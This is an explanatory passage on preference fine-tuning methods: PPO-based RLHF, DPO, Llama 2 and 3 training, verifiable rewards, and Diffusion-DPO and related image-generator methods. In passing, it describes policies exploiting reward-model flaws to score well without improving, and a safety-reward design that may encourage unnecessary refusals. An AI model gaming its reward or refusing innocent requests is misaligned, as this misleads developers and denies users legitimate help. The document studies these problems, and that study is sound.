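After the penalty, B has the higher total reward, although the reward model scored it lower than A. With any β below about 0.014, A would still have ranked first. β therefore sets how much the score must improve to offset a given departure from the starting model.

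If an answer is less likely under the policy than under its starting model, the log ratio is negative, and subtracting it raises the reward for that answer. But averaged over all the answers the policy generates, the log ratio equals the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, which is never below zero.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It prevents the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. A policy that moves away from such text can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

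### What the pretraining term repairs

The first PPO models got better at customers' requests but worse at several public language tests. Scores fell on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They worried that if aligning a model makes it less capable, people will have a reason to use the unaligned version.

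Their remedy was to keep training on some of GPT-3's original pretraining text during PPO. They call this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they normally mean by InstructGPT. Its full objective is

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π_RL(z)]

The first average runs over customers' prompts and the policy's answers to them. The second runs over passages z from the pretraining data, and it rises when the policy gives those passages a higher probability. Setting the coefficient γ to 0 gives plain PPO. OpenAI set it to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote. At each update, OpenAI calculated the gradients of the two terms one after the other and added them together.

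The added term reduced the performance drops on all the tests and put the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as those of the plain PPO model.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of raising β to keep the policy closer to its starting model, but the reward dropped considerably and performance on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Measuring the penalty from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the KL penalty is computed only on answers to customers' prompts. It therefore discourages change where OpenAI wanted it, and doesn't directly protect skills that those prompts seldom use.

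Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 12 times as much computing as training the largest SFT model. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

### How InstructGPT did

InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 had introductory text to help it. Customers had written the test prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results didn't change significantly.

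Much of InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 could have come from the supervised stage alone, so a comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model is a better measure of what the preference data added. InstructGPT won that comparison 73.4% of the time, where 50% would mean the two models were equally good.

Contractors also marked whether answers contained made-up facts. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text the user supplied, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine models of different sizes because there were too few examples to report each size separately. This is a large improvement, but InstructGPT's answers on these tasks still need checking.

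Other results were weaker. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that request the advantage disappeared. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. It also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to question them.

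InstructGPT followed some kinds of instruction that were rare in its training data. It answered questions about computer code more reliably than GPT-3 and could write a story in French when asked in French, although it often replied in English to instructions in other languages. The researchers supported this with examples they chose, but didn't measure these abilities systematically.

### Which of OpenAI's products used PPO

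These results describe the models in the paper, not the ones OpenAI sold. OpenAI said it had trained the models it sold by a slightly different method, but an index of its models that it later published for researchers showed that the difference was larger.

According to the index, OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by a method it called FeedME. This was supervised fine-tuning, without PPO, on answers that people had written and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. A reply to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported from the index that the successor, text-davinci-003, did use PPO with a reward model. So for most of 2022, customers who chose OpenAI's best-known instruction-following model were not using the method that had made InstructGPT famous.

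The mistake was easy to make. The post's author had spent months attributing odd behaviours of text-davinci-002 to RLHF, particularly its tendency to repeat nearly the same answer, and none of the dozens of people who heard this explanation corrected it. RLHF may still have played an indirect part. Another reply quotes Jan Leike as saying that the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with PPO, text-davinci-002 would have learned to imitate their behaviour.

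Comparing the named products also doesn't isolate the difference between the two methods. Microsoft's support answer *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* quotes the index's description of text-davinci-002 as a model built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on text and code. It describes text-davinci-003 only as an improvement on text-davinci-002. If a user found one product better than another, the cause could have been the base model, the data or the training method.

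### Meta's five rounds

FeedME kept the answers that people rated highest. Meta's main method, rejection sampling, works similarly, but a reward model rates the answers. For each prompt, the latest Llama 2-Chat wrote K answers, the best available reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on the highest-scoring answer as if a person had written it.

The benefit depends on how many answers the model writes. If one answer in ten is excellent, a set of 10 has a 65% chance of containing an excellent answer, and a set of 30 has a 96% chance. When Touvron and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per prompt, the highest score kept rising with the number of answers while the median score stayed the same. The gap between the two shows how much the model could gain by learning to write its best answer every time.

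The answers also have to differ from one another. Developers control this with the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. For an RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best when the model generated 10 to 100 answers. The best temperature changed during training, so Meta had to keep adjusting the setting.

Rejection sampling draws many answers to each prompt from the same fixed model, while PPO draws only one answer per prompt, from a model already updated on the previous batch. Repeating rejection sampling in rounds makes this difference smaller, because each round starts with answers from a better model.

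Meta collected preferences in weekly batches, using its newest models to write the answers, and trained five successive versions of the chat model:

| Version | Method |
|---|---|
| RLHF-V1 to V3 | Rejection sampling, with answers from the preceding version only |
| RLHF-V4 | Rejection sampling, with the best answers from all earlier versions |
| RLHF-V5 | The same, followed by PPO |

Meta trained each new version from the base model again, so the previous version's skills carried over only through the answers in the training data. In the next batch of comparisons, annotators saw answers from both versions. This gave Meta new training data and let it check whether the new version was better.

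Meta used only the 70-billion-parameter model to generate answers for rejection sampling. It then trained the smaller models on the selected answers, which passed on some of the large model's ability. Touvron and colleagues left the question of how this affected the smaller models for later study.

### Why RLHF-V3 got worse at rhyming

RLHF-V3 was better overall than earlier versions, but it had more trouble writing poems that rhyme. Touvron and colleagues noticed this by reading its output. They treat it as a case of forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning something new.

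Meta had trained V3 only on answers from V2. If V2 wrote slightly worse rhymes than V1, even the best of its K answers to a request for a poem might rhyme badly, and V3 would learn from that answer. The training data no longer included V1's better poems. The reward model can't prevent this kind of decline, because it only scores answers that the language model has already written.

From the next version on, Meta added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data, including those used for V1 and V2. A new version could then learn to write poems from one earlier version's answers and explanations from another's. Touvron and colleagues say this improved performance considerably and addressed the problem, but they give no figures, so it isn't clear how large the loss had been or which other skills it affected.

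Early versions of Llama 2-Chat also forgot instructions within a single conversation. If the user told them at the start to act as Napoleon or answer briefly, they stopped doing so after a few turns. Meta fixed this with a method called Ghost Attention. Meta first attached the instruction to every user message and had the latest model answer. It then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and trained a model to give the same final answer. The trained model behaved as though the user kept repeating the instruction, and followed instructions consistently for more than 20 turns.

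### Combining the safety and helpfulness scores

PPO needs one reward for each answer, but Meta had two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Meta used the safety score if it was below 0.15 or if the prompt was one Meta had tagged because it might provoke an unsafe answer. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

Suppose someone asks how to get rid of wasps in an attic, and the prompt has no tag. Answer A gives detailed instructions for filling the attic with poisonous gas. Answer B explains how to find the nest from a distance and when to call a pest controller.

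| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Safety score | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Score used without a tag | 0.10 (safety) | 0.60 (helpfulness) |
| Score used with a tag | 0.10 (safety) | 0.80 (safety) |

A has the higher helpfulness score, but its safety score is under the threshold, so B wins. With a safety score of 0.16 instead of 0.10, A would have received its helpfulness score of 0.90 and beaten B. A small error near the threshold can therefore reverse the outcome. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but it would also prevent more of the safe answers from receiving their helpfulness scores.

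The tags add a second layer of protection, but they may also encourage unnecessary refusals. Helpfulness has no direct effect on the reward for a tagged prompt, so when a user asks an innocent question about a dangerous subject, a polite refusal can score as high as a safe and useful answer.

The two scores lie between 0 and 1. Meta converted them back to an unbounded scale and adjusted them to a standard average and spread, which made training more stable. It then subtracted a KL penalty, with β = 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the larger ones. OpenAI used 0.02, but the two companies' rewards were on different scales, so these values don't show which company let its models change more.

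Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 rounds, using results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Each round with the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so the whole stage took about 18 to 37 hours.

### How Llama 2-Chat did against ChatGPT

During development, Meta compared versions mainly with its own reward models. This was fast but could favour models trained on those same rewards. By that measure, Llama 2-Chat overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

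Human raters found Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT more evenly matched. The test used about 4,000 prompts, some of them single messages and others longer conversations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Touvron and colleagues call the two models competitive, and these results don't support a stronger claim.

The prompts included no coding or reasoning, which probably helped Meta. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and the pretrained Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 29.9%. ChatGPT might well have won a test with many programming requests. Annotators also judged only the last answer in a conversation, so problems that users would notice earlier in the conversation didn't count. The result is good evidence that Meta had caught up with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT in everyday conversation,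 but it doesn't show that the models were equally capable.

Neither company's results show that PPO was necessary. OpenAI sold successful models without it, and Meta used it only in the last of five rounds.

### Deriving DPO from the same objective

PPO takes a lot of compute and can be unstable. OpenAI's setup used four networks at once: the policy, the model it started from, the reward model and the value function. The policy also had to generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to optimize the same objective with an ordinary loss on preference pairs.

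They begin with the objective that PPO maximises, without the pretraining term. For a given prompt x, the policy π should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

over the answers y that it writes. The reference model π_ref is normally the SFT model. The best possible policy has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The best policy then gives the first answer 73% of the time with β = 1, and 88% of the time with a weaker penalty of β = 0.5.

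To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

In practice nobody can calculate Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a preference pair belong to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is therefore the same for both and cancels. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice that needs only the policy and the reference model. Training the policy to make the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

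loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

As before, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. Each of the two terms serves as a score for one answer, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both scores are 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. Their difference is 1, which gives the rater's choice a predicted probability of 73% and lowers the loss to 0.31.

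Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. As in training a reward model, pairs scored in the wrong order have the strongest effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO needs no separate reward model or value function, and the policy doesn't generate answers during training. It uses only two networks, the policy and the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable than RLHF.

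It still depends on preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same problems with mistaken raters and conflicting tastes. It also keeps the KL penalty implicitly, through the reference model in the loss, and β still controls how far the policy should move from that model.

PPO with a reward model and DPO have the same best policy in theory, but they can give different results when data is limited. A reward model can score new answers to prompts that no rater has seen, so OpenAI could use unlabeled customer prompts in PPO. DPO learns only from the answers in its dataset. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake during training, the dataset has no pairs to correct it. A reward model also makes it easy to combine several goals, as Meta did with its safety rule, while with DPO developers have to decide how to combine them when they choose the pairs.

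Another weakness is that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose training lowers the log probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15. The difference is 10, as in the earlier example, so the loss is again 0.31. But the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely. The probability has gone to other answers, which raters may never have seen.

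Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling the sentiment of text, on summarisation and on single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They report that it did at least as well as PPO. These tests were on a much smaller scale than InstructGPT's, so the more convincing evidence came when large developers adopted the method.

### Meta's change of method for Llama 3

Meta used DPO instead of PPO for Llama 3, which it released in 2024 with up to 405 billion parameters. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and gave better results, especially on a test of how well models follow precise instructions.

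Meta kept much of the Llama 2 process for Llama 3. It went through six rounds, collected new preferences in each, and still trained a reward model. For each prompt, the latest chat model wrote between 10 and 30 answers, and the reward model picked one for supervised fine-tuning. Meta then trained the model further with DPO, where Llama 2-Chat had used PPO. It therefore still used the reward model to choose training examples, but no longer to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

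Meta mainly used its most recent preference batches for DPO, with answers from the best models of earlier rounds. These answers resemble what the current policy would write, which partly makes up for DPO not generating new ones. Meta also discarded pairs whose answers the annotator found similar, although it had included such pairs when training Llama 2's reward models. Annotators could now improve the winning answer, which gave Meta a third answer that ranked above the other two.

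Meta changed the DPO loss in two ways. First, it left out the formatting tokens that every answer contains, such as the marker that ends it. DPO raises the probability of these tokens in the preferred answer and lowers it in the rejected one, and Meta suspected that this conflict made the model repeat its endings or stop abruptly. Second, it added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards the policy for giving the preferred answer a high probability. This counteracts DPO's tendency to make both answers less likely.

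For programming, Meta relied less on human preferences. It had Llama 3 write solutions to a large set of problems, ran the solutions against tests, and returned the error messages so the model could try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta kept only the conversations whose code passed every check, and included about a million of them in the supervised training data.

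### Preferences beside rewards that a program can verify

Llama 3's developers used the tests to select which answers the model would imitate. Developers can also use a test result directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. A program checks the model's final answer to a maths problem against the known solution, or runs the model's code, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model can't raise this reward just by sounding convincing, but it may still exploit flaws in the tests.

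DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this approach widely known. DeepSeek trained it on maths, programming and logic using rewards based on fixed rules. The company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a policy can exploit their mistakes during long training. It did use learned reward models to make answers to general requests helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on preference rewards had started to produce answers that scored well without being better.

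Alibaba's Qwen3, from the same year, divides the work in a similar way. Its last stage of training uses fixed rules where a program can check the answer, and another model to compare the response with a reference answer where one exists. For everything else, such as stories or advice, it uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Preference data was first needed for requests like these because nobody can write a test for them.

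Preferences now come from people less often. DeepSeek had one of its own models choose between answers to create the pairs for its helpfulness reward model. For Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In many of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. This method costs little and gives DPO a clear difference to learn from, but the labels are based only on which model wrote each answer, and nobody has checked whether readers would make the same choice.

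## Fine-tuning image models on Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore only to choose among finished images. Other researchers have since fine-tuned generators in two main ways. Diffusion-DPO trains a generator directly on the choices recorded in Pick-a-Pic, while reinforcement learning trains it to score well on PickScore or a similar reward model.

### Choosing one image out of 100

The selection experiment used 100 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set and one generator, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. For each prompt, Kirstain and colleagues combined 5 samples of initial noise with 20 templates to make 100 images. One template was the plain prompt, and others added words such as "breathtaking" or "award-winning". PickScore selected one of the 100 images, and raters compared it with an image chosen in another way:

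| Image compared with PickScore's choice | Raters preferred PickScore's choice |
|---|---|
| A random image made from the plain prompt | 71.4% |
| A random image from all 100 | 82.0% |
| CLIP-H's choice | 71.3% |
| An aesthetics predictor's choice | 85.1% |

CLIP-H's choice from the 100 images did no better against PickScore's choice than a single image from the plain prompt did. Making many images therefore helps only if the program that selects among them is good. The templates didn't help by themselves, since a random image from all 100 lost to PickScore's choice more often than one from the plain prompt did. The aesthetics predictor did worst, probably because it ignores the prompt. CLIP-H scored PickScore's choice as a better fit to the prompt than the predictor's choice for 90.5% of prompts.

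The raters were again the researchers' friends and colleagues. With 100 prompts, chance could move a rate near 71% by about nine points in either direction, which is not enough to explain PickScore's advantage. However, selection adds computation to every request, while fine-tuning is done only once.

### Why the language methods don't carry over directly

Both PPO and DPO compare how probable an output is under the policy and under its starting model. This is easy for a language model, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model reaches an image through a series of noisier ones, and a vast number of such series can end in the same image. Computing the image's exact probability would mean summing over all of them, which *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes as intractable. The paper adds that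 storing the intermediate images during training takes a lot of memory.

A single step is much easier to handle because its probability has a simple formula. The network predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds a little random noise, so the next image follows a normal distribution centred on the prediction. Many methods therefore treat image generation as a sequence of decisions and train the generator one step at a time.

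### Diffusion-DPO, from the DPO loss to denoising errors

Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO in 2023. It begins with the DPO loss used for language models, with a preferred image x^w and a rejected image x^l for a prompt c in place of the two answers. The loss needs a log ratio for each image, which compares its probability under the generator in training with its probability under a frozen copy of the original. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, so Wallace and colleagues replaced them in four steps:

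1. They replaced the probability of each image with the probability of a whole path from pure noise to that image. A path's probability is a product of step probabilities, so its log ratio is a sum with one term for each of the T steps.
2. They replaced the sum with T times a single, randomly chosen step. This requires moving an average outside the function −log σ. Because the function is convex, the move can only raise the loss, so training lowers an upper limit on the original loss.
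3. They replaced the generator's own paths with simpler ones. The dataset contains only finished images, and finding the paths by which the generator would have reached them is also intractable. Adding noise to the finished image gives an approximate substitute.
4. They rewrote the log ratio for each step as a difference between prediction errors.

The last step works because of how diffusion models learn. In ordinary training, a developer adds random noise ε to an image x₀ to get

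x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ᾱ_t sets how much of the image remains at step t. The network sees x_t and tries to predict ε. Its denoising error is e(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖², the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise. Under a normal distribution, an outcome is less likely the further it is from the centre. A smaller error therefore means that the generator is more likely to take the step back towards the image. If e_ref is the frozen copy's error, substituting the errors gives the loss used in training:

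loss = −log σ(−β[(e(x^w) − e_ref(x^w)) − (e(x^l) − e_ref(x^l))])

The constants, including T, are now part of β. Each pair needs four predictions, because each of the two networks makes one for each image.

Suppose β is 1,000 and the pair consists of two images of pandas. At the chosen step, the generator's error on the preferred image is 0.0005 lower than the original generator's, and its error on the rejected image is 0.0005 higher. The expression in square brackets is −0.001, and multiplying it by −β gives 1. The predicted probability of the user's choice is then 73% and the loss is 0.31, compared with 50% and 0.69 at the start of training.

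One weakness is that the loss applies the same preference to every step. A user may have rejected an image of a panda because of one badly drawn paw, but training also changes the steps that set the composition. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that later methods get better results by letting the preference vary between steps.

### How much Diffusion-DPO improves a generator

Wallace and colleagues reported that people preferred their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to the original. Later papers mostly use scoring programs to compare methods. For each prompt, the original and the fine-tuned generator each make an image, and the image with the higher score wins.

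Two teams tested Diffusion-DPO this way on the same public set of prompts, HPS v2. They were Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, and Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*. The table gives the share of prompts on which the fine-tuned generator won:

| Scoring program | SD 1.5, Li and colleagues | SD 1.5, Fu and colleagues | SDXL, Li and colleagues | SDXL, Fu and colleagues |
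|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 77.5% | 76.4% | 70.5% | 48.3% |
| HPS v2 | 69.3% | 69.5% | 81.3% | 63.4% |
| ImageReward | 64.5% | 63.5% | 68.8% | 59.1% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 69.5% | 66.9% | 59.3% | 52.5% |
| CLIP | 57.8% | 57.5% | 61.8% | 48.4% |

The teams agree almost exactly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older and weaker generator. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) also reports a clear gain there, with an average win rate of 62% over six scoring programs. On SDXL, Li and colleagues found a large improvement by PickScore, while Fu and colleagues found none. Both teams used 50 denoising steps and the same guidance scale, but their scores for the original SDXL also differ, so their conditions for generating its images probably differed in some other way. *InPO* (2025) reports consistent gains on both generators, which suggests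 that the improvement on SDXL is real, but its size is uncertain.

A simpler alternative is to train only on the preferred images. Li and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning, a term the language projects also use. With SD 1.5 and the same prompts, the fine-tuned model beat the original 89.0% of the time by HPS v2 and 81.5% by ImageReward, well above Diffusion-DPO's rates. On SDXL, Li and colleagues found that this training improved PickScore results only slightly, and Fu and colleagues found that it made the model worse.

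The likely reason is the quality of the dataset's images. Many came from Dreamlike, an improved version of SD 1.5, and from early versions of SDXL. SD 1.5 can improve by imitating them, but SDXL already makes better images than many of the ones users preferred. A comparison can still be useful when both images are poor, because it indicates which differences people care about. *Linear-DPO* (2026) supports this, reporting gains from a DPO variant even though many of its training images came from SD 1.4 and 1.5.

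### When a wider gap makes the preferred image worse

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error. In the panda example, the loss would also have been 0.31 if the generator had got worse at making both images, with the error rising by 0.001 on the preferred panda and by 0.002 on the rejected one.

When Fu and colleagues trained SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2, the gap between the errors on the preferred and rejected images widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise, a weakness shared by DPO for text. With longer training, the model's images became oversaturated and developed odd textures.

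The two images in a pair come from the same prompt and have much in common, so a change that makes the rejected image harder to produce can affect the preferred one too. Suppose a generator has only two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 1 to the preferred image's error and 2 to the rejected image's. Raising the second by one unit adds 1 to the rejected image's error and leaves the preferred image's unchanged.

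Moving the parameters by (−1, 0) lowers the preferred image's error, and moving them by (2, 1) raises the rejected image's error. If both images count equally, the total move is (1, 1), which raises the preferred image's error because the first parameter goes up. If the rejected image counts half as much, the total is (0, 0.5), which widens the gap between the two errors without raising the preferred image's error.

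Diffusion-SDPO, the remedy proposed by Fu and colleagues, calculates this weight at every training step. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the errors on the preferred and rejected images, the weight λ on the rejected image must satisfy

λ ≤ ‖g_w‖² / (g_w · g_l)

In the example, the limit is 1/2. If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, raising the rejected image's error doesn't harm the preferred image, and λ stays at 1. Calculating the gradients for all of a real generator's parameters would make training about 70% slower. Fu and colleagues therefore use the gradients with respect to the network's output, which training already computes, and lower the limit as a safety margin. A training step then takes 184 seconds instead of 183. The guarantee holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters change.

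Diffusion-SDPO beat plain Diffusion-DPO in 67.9% of comparisons on SD 1.5 and 55.1% on SDXL, averaged over five scoring programs. Part of the benefit comes from giving rejected images less influence. On SD 1.5, a fixed weight produced nearly two thirds of the PickScore gain from the adjustable weight. Supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred images did about as well as Diffusion-SDPO on SD 1.5, with a slightly lower PickScore but higher HPS v2 and ImageReward scores. The case for Diffusion-SDPO is therefore stronger on SDXL, where supervised fine-tuning lowered most of the scores.

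The most dramatic result is for FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator with 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues trained it on their own preference pairs and tested it with, among other measures, GenEval, which uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects:

| Version of FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2252 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.1998 | 0.23 |
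| Diffusion-DPO with a learning rate 100 times lower | 0.2253 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2314 | 0.71 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the generator at the higher learning rate and changed almost nothing at the lower one. A rate between the two might have worked without the safeguard, so the table doesn't show that FLUX.1-dev needs it. But the safeguard does make the choice of learning rate less risky. All these results come from automatic scores, and no human raters compared the images.

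### DMPO and the trouble with PickScore as a judge

Li and colleagues see a different problem with Diffusion-DPO. They argue that it pushes a generator to cover everything people might like, which can dilute the results. Their method, DMPO, concentrates on what people like most by reversing the KL divergence between the trained generator and the ideal one. The penalty is usually high when the generator fails to produce something people like. With the direction reversed, it is high when the generator produces something people don't like, and lower when the generator leaves out some popular kinds of image.

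DMPO uses the same comparison of denoising errors as Diffusion-DPO. If u is the quantity to which Diffusion-DPO applies −log σ, the DMPO loss is

loss = σ(u) log(σ(u) / (1 − α)) + σ(−u) log(σ(−u) / α)

This loss is lowest when u = log((1 − α) / α), which is about 4.6 for the value α = 0.01 that Li and colleagues used on SD 1.5. Widening the gap beyond that point raises the loss, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Fu and colleagues found that the error on the preferred image drifted upwards under DMPO too, despite this limit on the gap, and that adding their safeguard improved the results.

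Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between the methods with a small network that generates points on a plane. The preferred points in its training data came from two clusters, with 60% in one and 40% in the other. Diffusion-DPO spread its points fairly evenly, while DMPO gathered them around the larger cluster. Favoring the larger cluster produces sharper images if the smaller one is noise. But if 40% of users have a different taste, DMPO may largely ignore it.

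In the main comparison, Li and colleagues used DMPO to fine-tune SD 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 851,293 non-tied pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2. They tested each version on three sets of prompts, and DMPO had the highest average PickScore in all nine combinations. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, its images had a higher PickScore than the original generator's 82.4% of the time for SD 1.5, 75.2% for SDXL and 65.2% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The corresponding figures for Diffusion-DPO were 73.2%, 74.5% and 61.5%. Older preference data can apparently still improve a newer generator, but by less.

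However, a higher PickScore after training on Pick-a-Pic is not independent evidence of better images, because PickScore was trained on choices by users of the same application. If these users had an unusual taste, training would move the generator towards it, and its PickScore would rise. The problem is even more direct when PickScore is also the reward in reinforcement learning.

DMPO's measured advantage on SD 1.5 depends heavily on the scoring program. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, DMPO beat supervised fine-tuning 67.2% of the time by PickScore, but only 50.2% to 53.2% by the other four scoring programs. DMPO may have matched Pick-a-Pic users' preferences more closely without making images that other people would like more. HPS v2 and ImageReward were trained on other people's choices, so they are better checks than PickScore, though they could share some of its biases.

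Li and colleagues also had people compare images from SD 1.5 without knowing which method had made them. They paired DMPO with each alternative on 100 prompts and collected 1,500 judgments. Annotators chose which image they preferred overall, which looked better, and which fitted the prompt better. They report that DMPO clearly won on all three. This is stronger evidence for their method than any PickScore, but it covers only SD 1.5, the weakest of the three generators.

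### Reinforcement learning for image generators

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes new images during training and a reward model scores them, so training doesn't need stored pairs of images. DDPO, by Black and colleagues, was an early method of this kind. It treats each denoising step as an action and adjusts the probabilities of all the steps that led to an image according to the finished image's reward. One version limits the size of updates as PPO does. Black and colleagues tried rewards for attractiveness, fit to the prompt and how well the image file compresses. DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, added a KL penalty to keep the generator close to its original version.

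PickScore is a neural network and an image is a grid of continuous values, so a developer can also calculate how a small change to each value would affect the score. Methods such as DRaFT and AlignProp pass this information back through the denoising steps to adjust the generator's parameters. Developers can't do the same directly with text because a language model chooses separate tokens. These methods learn from fewer images than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they use a lot of memory, and the generator may learn to make images that score well but look worse.

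Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use flow matching. The network learns which way to move from noise towards an image, and sampling adds no further noise, so the initial noise and the prompt completely determine the image. This suits users, but reinforcement learning needs variation between attempts and a probability for each step.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding random noise at each step and correcting the direction of movement to compensate. Each step now has a probability that training can raise or lower, while the overall distribution of images at every stage in theory stays the same.

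Flow-GRPO then makes a group of images for each prompt and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four panda images receive rewards of 21, 22, 22 and 23. The average is 22 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the steps that led to the best image more likely and those that led to the worst less likely. The group average replaces the separate value network that OpenAI needed for PPO. However, rewards of 22.00, 22.01, 22.01 and 22.02 would give the same advantages, so a negligible difference in reward can affect training as much as a large one.

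To save time, Liu and colleagues used 10 denoising steps per image during training and the usual 40 afterwards. They tested Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three rewards. With GenEval's own automatic check as the reward, accuracy on GenEval rose from 63% to 95%. With the accuracy of text on signs as the reward, that accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. The third reward, for human preference, was PickScore. Without a KL penalty, the images for a prompt became too alike, though the measures of image quality didn't fall. With a suitable penalty, the generator could still reach a high reward, but training took longer.

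GenEval was both the reward and the test, so the rise to 95% shows that the generator learned to pass GenEval's checks. Liu and colleagues kept the test prompts out of training and found that other measures of image quality hardly changed, so the generator is unlikely to have just exploited flaws in the checks. Counting objects correctly is also useful in itself. But the result is weak evidence about how well reinforcement learning can teach a generator which images people prefer.

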